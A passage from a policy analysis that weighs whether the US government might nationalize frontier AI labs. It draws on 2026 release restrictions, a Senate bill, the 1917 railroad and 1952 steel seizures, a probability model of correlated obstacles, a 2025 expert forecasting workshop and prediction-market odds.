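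Officials clearly wanted some control over every powerful new model, not only Anthropic's. On 26 June OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. It had to wait 12 days for permission to release them widely, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Officials may have been harsher with Anthropic because of their earlier dispute, but a wish to punish Anthropic does not explain the limits on OpenAI.

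In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The review framework is still secret, so outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner had made the case in more detail in August for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He argued that the steps together had created a licensing system, though no single step had. A lab that has watched the government remove a competitor's model will treat a polite request as an order. He accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wanted Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Ball, from the centre-right, also concluded that the voluntary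 system was really compulsory.

A system that depends on implied threats is fragile. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully require licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. But a court can act only if a lab sues, and OpenAI preferred waiting 12 days to suing.

The government has so far used this power mainly to delay products. The power lets it keep a finished model off the market for a few weeks, but not choose what a lab trains or make the lab build something for the military. Aschenbrenner's project would require much more, including authority over researchers, chips and research goals.

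### Substitute for nationalization or step towards it

Congress has considered studying nationalization. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would make developers of the largest models submit them to the Department of Energy for testing and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. A company that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

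The department would also have to develop "options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures" to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". Any nationalization would require a further law. Still, a conservative Republican included nationalization in a bill, and he and Blumenthal treated it as something the government might turn to after testing and regulation.

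The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day the two senators introduced it. LegisLetter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action by June 2026. Like the Sanders bill, this bill will lapse on 3 January.

The government's growing control over the labs may make formal nationalization unnecessary. If officials can test models, delay releases and buy what they need, they gain little by also taking on a lab's losses, lawsuits and staff. Cheng and Katzke expected roughly this outcome. But control could also lead to ownership, because officials learn how the labs work, become dependent on them, and find that each new power leaves some important decision in private hands.

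The history of American defence companies supports the first interpretation. Lockheed depended heavily on the Pentagon and was close to bankruptcy in 1971. Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to the company rather than taking it over, and the measure passed the Senate by one vote. Lockheed repaid the loans and stayed private.

Britain took two nuclear defence companies into public ownership in 2021, but neither purchase is much of a precedent for buying a frontier lab. One company operated the nuclear weapons establishment, which a private group had run under contract for more than two decades. The other, Sheffield Forgemasters, makes steel parts for nuclear submarines. The defence ministry bought it because the ministry needed its factory and the factory needed heavy investment. The weapons sites were already public property, and Forgemasters cost less than £3 million. A frontier lab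 is far more expensive and has other investors.

Both interpretations predict more regulation, so officials' response to a failed control would be better evidence of which one is right. Suppose a lab refused to train a military model and won in court. If Congress responded by strengthening the Defense Production Act or passing a licensing law with published standards and a right of appeal, it would be settling for control. If officials asked for board seats, commissioned a valuation of the lab or included a right to buy it in its next contract, they would be preparing for ownership.

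The source of a lab's money would be another clue to whether the government will nationalize it. If release delays and secrecy rules drove away so many customers that the government had to cover most of the lab's costs, taxpayers would carry the risk while shareholders kept any profit. Congress might then prefer to own the company. If commercial customers kept paying for most of the research, the government would have a good reason to leave the lab in private hands.

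So far the evidence favours the view that government control is a substitute for nationalization. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers and the courts, and when Mythos alarmed officials, they used export controls. The ownership stakes that Trump discussed with AI companies in the same months were too small to give the government control of a lab. But Anthropic had strong competitors throughout, and the government has not yet faced a refusal from a lab it could not replace.

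## Past emergencies and the combined weight of the objections

The government has, however, taken control of industries that it could not replace. In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads, and the government ran them for 26 months. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the steel industry, and the Supreme Court made him give it back within eight weeks. In both cases the government controlled the companies without owning them, but the cases are still useful tests of the four objections because both industries were large and politically powerful.

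### The railroads, 1917–1920

The United States had about 260,000 miles of railroad in 1917, owned by 441 companies. European orders for munitions had been crowding the Atlantic ports since 1914, and from April 1917 the railroads also had to carry soldiers and army supplies. The ports could not unload freight as fast as it arrived, so thousands of full cars stood in the yards while shippers inland waited for empty ones. By November the country was about 158,000 cars short, Burns reports in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*.

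The companies first tried to solve the problem themselves. Five executives formed a Railroads' War Board to run the network as a single system, but antitrust law limited how far competitors could cooperate. The Interstate Commerce Commission had also refused to let the companies raise their rates. Wilson took over the railroads only after this, using a wartime power from a 1916 army spending law. He put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge, and the companies' presidents stayed on as McAdoo's agents. McAdoo cancelled duplicate passenger trains, made the companies share tracks and terminals, and ordered about 100,000 freight cars.

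The owners learned three months later what they would receive. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government would keep anything the railroads earned above that and cover any shortfall, initially from a $500 million fund. A company that rejected the offer could take up to 90 per cent of the estimated sum and claim the rest before referees and then in court. In return, companies needed the president's approval to raise dividends or issue new shares and bonds.

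The government rented the railroads for around $900 million a year, which let it avoid the purchase price. They were worth about $16 billion, roughly a quarter of annual national output. OpenAI's November valuation is about 4 per cent of today's GDP, so buying the railroads would have cost more than six times as much, relative to the economy, as buying OpenAI at that valuation.

A government that wanted temporary control of a frontier lab could copy the railroad arrangement, but not its compensation formula. A payment based on average operating income over three years would give OpenAI nothing, because it has been losing money. The 1918 law let the president agree on a different sum with railroads whose recent investments had not yet shown up in their income. Every frontier lab would ask for the same exception, which would reopen the argument over what each lab is worth.

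Railroad managers feared that the rental would become a permanent takeover, according to Burns, and owners complained that the government had based their payments on years of low earnings. But they also had reasons to cooperate, since their costs were rising and the government was offering them a guaranteed income. Railroad shares rose when the news came out. McAdoo then raised freight rates by at least 25 per cent, which the companies had been unable to get from their regulator.

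The government lost about $1.1 billion on the railroads, largely because wages and other costs rose faster than revenue. The same share of GDP today would be about $450 billion. In return, the government got less congestion but not much more transport. Freight traffic in 1918 was only 1.8 per cent above the record set in 1917, though the railroads carried it with fewer trains.

Soon after the war ended in November 1918, McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control of the railroads for five years. He thought they needed huge investments that private owners were unlikely to make, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts. His successor, Walker Hines, also asked for five years, and the unions wanted permanent public ownership. The companies wanted their railroads back, and Congress sided with them. In 1918 it had promised to return the railroads within 21 months of a peace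 treaty, and had written into the law that federal control was an emergency measure and implied nothing about future policy on ownership.

The owners got their railroads back on 1 March 1920, with a guaranteed profit for six months and more than $530 million of federal money, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. Congress also gave the Interstate Commerce Commission new powers over mergers and line closures, so the government regulated the railroads more heavily than before the war even after it stopped running them.

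Writers still disagree about whether to call the 1917 federal takeover of the railroads a nationalization. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* describes the railroads as nationalized, while EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* stresses that they remained in private ownership. The takeover is therefore a precedent for the government leasing OpenAI rather than owning it.

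### The steel mills, 1952

During the Korean War the government controlled wages and prices to limit inflation. In March 1952 a federal board recommended a pay rise for steelworkers. The companies would agree only if the government let them raise the price of steel by about $12 a ton, which Truman thought excessive. The steelworkers' union had postponed a strike several times and now planned to stop work on 9 April.

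Truman could have sought a court order delaying the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labour law that Congress had passed over his veto. He considered this unfair to the union, which had already waited more than 80 days. A few hours before the strike was due, he announced on radio and television that his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, would take over the mills. He argued that soldiers in Korea would be in danger if steel production stopped. The companies' presidents became the government's managers, as in 1917, and the workers stayed at their jobs.

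The industry's lawyers went to a judge's home that night to ask for an order stopping the seizure. The next evening Clarence Randall, the president of Inland Steel, accused Truman on national television of returning a political favor to the unions. Most newspapers were hostile, and in a Gallup poll more people opposed the seizure than supported it. Some House members introduced resolutions to impeach Truman, and the Senate voted to deny him money for running the mills. Truman had invited Congress to overrule him or pass its own law, but it did neither.

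On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman the power to seize the mills. Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories during strikes when it wrote the 1947 law. In a separate opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The steelworkers walked out the day of the ruling, beginning a strike that lasted 53 days. They got a pay rise, and the companies got a price increase of more than $5 a ton.

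The decision still allows a president to seize property when Congress has authorized it. Black mentioned two laws that allowed the government to take property under conditions that Truman had not met. One, a section of the Defense Production Act, expired in 1953. The other, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain military orders. It covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether an AI model is either. A president who seized a lab under that law would have a better case than Truman had, but the law would not give the government the company's shares.

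### Which objections held

The table shows how each objection fared.

| Objection | Railroads, 1917–1920 | Steel, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| A takeover costs too much | Did not prevent control, because the government paid rent. No one tried a purchase. | Not tested. The seizure ended before the government had to compensate the companies. |
| The industry is too powerful | Failed to prevent control, but the companies got good terms and their railroads back. | Held. The companies won in court. |
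| Americans distrust state ownership | Failed during the war and held afterwards. | Partly held. The seizure was unpopular, but Congress did not end it. |
| The government does not need ownership | Held. A voluntary partnership failed, but temporary control was enough. | Held. Truman wanted only to keep the mills open and had another legal way to delay the strike. |

Much of the difference between the two outcomes was legal. Congress had authorized Wilson to take over the railroads, but it had declined to give Truman the power he used to seize the steel mills. The financial terms also mattered. Wilson offered the railroads a guaranteed income, whereas the steel companies expected the government to raise wages at their expense. An industry is more likely to fight when it expects to lose money, so a future president could probably weaken the labs' resistance by paying them well, if Congress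 provided the money.

The fourth objection has the strongest historical support. In both cases the government wanted an industry to keep working through an emergency, and control was enough for that. Aschenbrenner's project would last longer and have a more ambitious aim, so officials might be less satisfied with temporary control. But even McAdoo, who had run the railroads and wanted to keep them, asked for five more years of control rather than a purchase.

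Two cases cannot show how often the objections hold. They are famous because a president acted, and an estimate would also have to count the emergencies in which no president did. For example, the railroads stayed under private management through the Second World War, apart from three weeks when Franklin Roosevelt seized them to prevent a strike. According to Burns, the companies kept control partly because they were determined to avoid another takeover. Frontier labs might cooperate with the government in a crisis for the same reason.

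We could learn very little from the two cases about how often takeover attempts succeed, even if they had been picked at random. If we count the railroads as a success and steel as a failure, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1 to 99 per cent. The cases are more useful for showing how an emergency can weaken several objections at once, as it did in 1917.

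### Why the objections cannot simply be multiplied

The chances of overcoming each of the four obstacles can be multiplied to estimate the chance of overcoming them all only if the obstacles are independent, meaning that overcoming one would not make overcoming the others any more likely. They may not be independent, because a war or a catastrophic attack could weaken all four.

Suppose there is a 15 per cent chance of a severe AI crisis in some period. In a crisis, the government has an 80 per cent chance of overcoming each of the four obstacles. Without one, it has a 20 per cent chance. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The overall chance of overcoming any particular obstacle is

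0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Someone who treated the obstacles as independent would calculate 0.29⁴, or about 0.7 per cent. But the crisis either happens or doesn't, and it affects every obstacle. The correct calculation works out the chance of overcoming all four in each situation and then combines the results:

0.15 × 0.8⁴ + 0.85 × 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.063.

The answer is 6.3 per cent, about nine times the earlier figure, even though each obstacle is as strong as before. About 98 per cent of that figure comes from the crisis.

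We can also do the calculation one obstacle at a time. The chance of overcoming the first is 29 per cent. But if Congress has just voted a trillion dollars for AI, there is probably a crisis, which is likely to weaken the other obstacles too. The chance of overcoming the second therefore rises to 45 per cent, the third to 64 per cent and the fourth to 75 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a 6.3 per cent chance of overcoming all four.

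The result is sensitive to the assumptions about the crisis, as the next table shows. The chance of overcoming each obstacle without a crisis is 20 per cent throughout.

| Chance of a crisis | Chance of overcoming each obstacle in a crisis | All four, if independent | All four, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 60% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 15% | 80% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
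| 15% | 95% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| 30% | 80% | 2.1% | 12.4% |

Someone who expects nationalization therefore has to show both that a severe crisis is fairly likely and that it would weaken every obstacle. The second claim is easier to doubt. A stock market crash would make the labs cheaper, as the 2008 crash did with the companies the government rescued, but it would not give officials a military reason to own them. A cyberattack carried out with AI might give them that reason but leave the price almost unchanged. Legal obstacles might also remain, since even during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills.

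The steel case also suggests a fifth obstacle, the courts. If the government had the same chances of overcoming it as of overcoming each of the other four, the result would fall from 6.3 to 4.9 per cent. An act of Congress would remove much of that obstacle, so the courts matter most when a president acts alone.

The model also assumes that, once a crisis has begun, each obstacle is overcome independently of the others, which might not be true. If the public mood decided everything, the obstacles would tend to be overcome together, and the combined probability could be as high as 12 per cent. If overcoming one obstacle made another harder to overcome, it could be as low as 3 per cent. For example, a president who took strong emergency control of the labs would have less reason to buy them.

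### The 2025 workshop

The most careful published forecast of the government's role comes from a three-hour online workshop in 2025, described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. The organizers invited 26 people, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on American AI policy, with experience at places such as the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory.

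The participants followed a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each first gave a private estimate with reasons. Everyone then saw the others' answers under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 past American technologies, and could revise their own estimates. After a discussion, they made final forecasts, which did not have to agree, and the organizers averaged them.

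The forecast concerned a system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms and designs ten times as fast. In principle, one could test a system by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build the first AIR-10 system by the end of 2035, and estimate the chance that a project led by the US government would build it.

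A project counted as government-led if the government decided whether and when to start or stop developing the system, and acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent. The policy experts gave 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. Participants also divided their estimates among five kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Average estimate |
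|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more labs | 14% |
| One private lab works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A single government lab does all the work | 4% |
| A private lab starts the work and a government lab finishes it ("nationalization") | 4% |
| The government legally compels one private lab to do the work | 3% |

A government-led project therefore need not involve formal nationalization. Under a consortium, a contract or compulsion, the labs could keep their shareholders and managers while the government received the model and decided when to start training. Those three categories make up 26 of the 34 percentage points.

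The 4 per cent estimate for nationalization also covers a different set of cases from formal nationalization. It includes cases in which the government takes only the unfinished model and leaves the company alone. It excludes takeovers before the final project begins, which would count as a government lab, and takeovers after the model is finished. Two participants thought the government was more likely to nationalize a company after seeing impressive results than halfway through training.

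The participants gave reasons similar to the four objections. Three thought the public and lobbyists would oppose nationalization, and four expected the government to let private companies lead, because of pro-market principles or its own lack of expertise. One participant said a consortium might need coordination more than government money. But five thought compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. The organizers also concluded that a major national security shock could make the government willing to spend much more. The shared cause in the calculation above works the same way.

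The workshop's low figure for compulsion refers to forcing a company to build AIR-10 and hand it over. Two participants thought this would be unnecessary because companies were already trying to build it. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in February 2026 wouldn't count as compulsion in this sense, because the Pentagon wanted looser terms for an existing model. The de facto licensing that emerged in June wouldn't count as a government-led project either, because officials could delay a release without deciding what a lab trained.

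The workshop's estimates are very uncertain, and the procedure did little to reduce the uncertainty. Participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones, and on the main question the average width of their intervals grew slightly, from 49 to 50 percentage points. The 35 historical cases, none of which was a nationalization, were not much help because the answer depended on which technologies one thought AI resembled. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of earlier AI developments. Weighting all five groups of technologies equally gave 59 per cent, and the participants' estimates were well below that.

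### Betting and forecasting sites

Several websites publish odds on a government takeover. Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting. PredictMarketCap recorded a Kalshi price equivalent to a 37 per cent chance on 18 March 2026, and Octagon AI recorded 40 per cent by June. Manifold's questions include *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* and *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*. The table gives the latest recorded odds for these and for two Metaculus questions, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) and the older *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*. None of these odds reflect the events of this autumn.

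| Source | What has to happen | Odds | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon AI (Kalshi) | The government takes "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 |
| *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 1 January 2030 | 47% | September 2025 |
| The same page | "Soft nationalization" of any frontier AI company by 1 January 2030 | 78% | September 2025 |
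| *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* | The government "assumes ownership or control" of a major AI laboratory before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 |
| Metaculus | The government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a nationalized organization | 12% | December 2024 |

Manifold's "hard nationalization" is the closest match to formal nationalization. It requires the government to acquire either majority ownership and voting rights or "comprehensive control". Comprehensive control would normally involve most of four conditions: all staff become federal employees with security clearances, the government appoints or approves executives, it owns and classifies the research, and it becomes the only legal distributor of the company's products. A company could therefore count as nationalized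 while private investors still owned it.

"Soft nationalization" is much easier to reach. Short of a hard nationalization, it requires measures from two of three groups: management, operations and finance. A licence for large training runs and a golden share with a veto over major decisions would together be enough. A passive stake like the government's in Intel would not count, because the government must own more than 25 per cent of the voting shares to meet the ownership threshold.

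Kalshi's question is broader in a different way, because it covers any private AI company or project. Control of a small start-up would count as much as control of OpenAI. Octagon AI also found that people had traded only 419 contracts. Each pays $1 if the bet succeeds, so very little money supported the 40 per cent figure, and one determined bettor could have moved it. In April the price fell by nine percentage points and recovered two days later.

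These prediction markets are too thinly traded and too loosely defined to outweigh the workshop, but Manifold's figures fit the idea that nationalizations of different labs would share a cause. In September 2025 its users gave a 21 per cent chance of hard nationalization for OpenAI, 25 for Anthropic, 19 for Google DeepMind, 30 for xAI and 39 for some other frontier company. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80 per cent. Manifold's users put it at 47 per cent, which makes sense if they expected the government to take over several labs in the same crisis or none at all.
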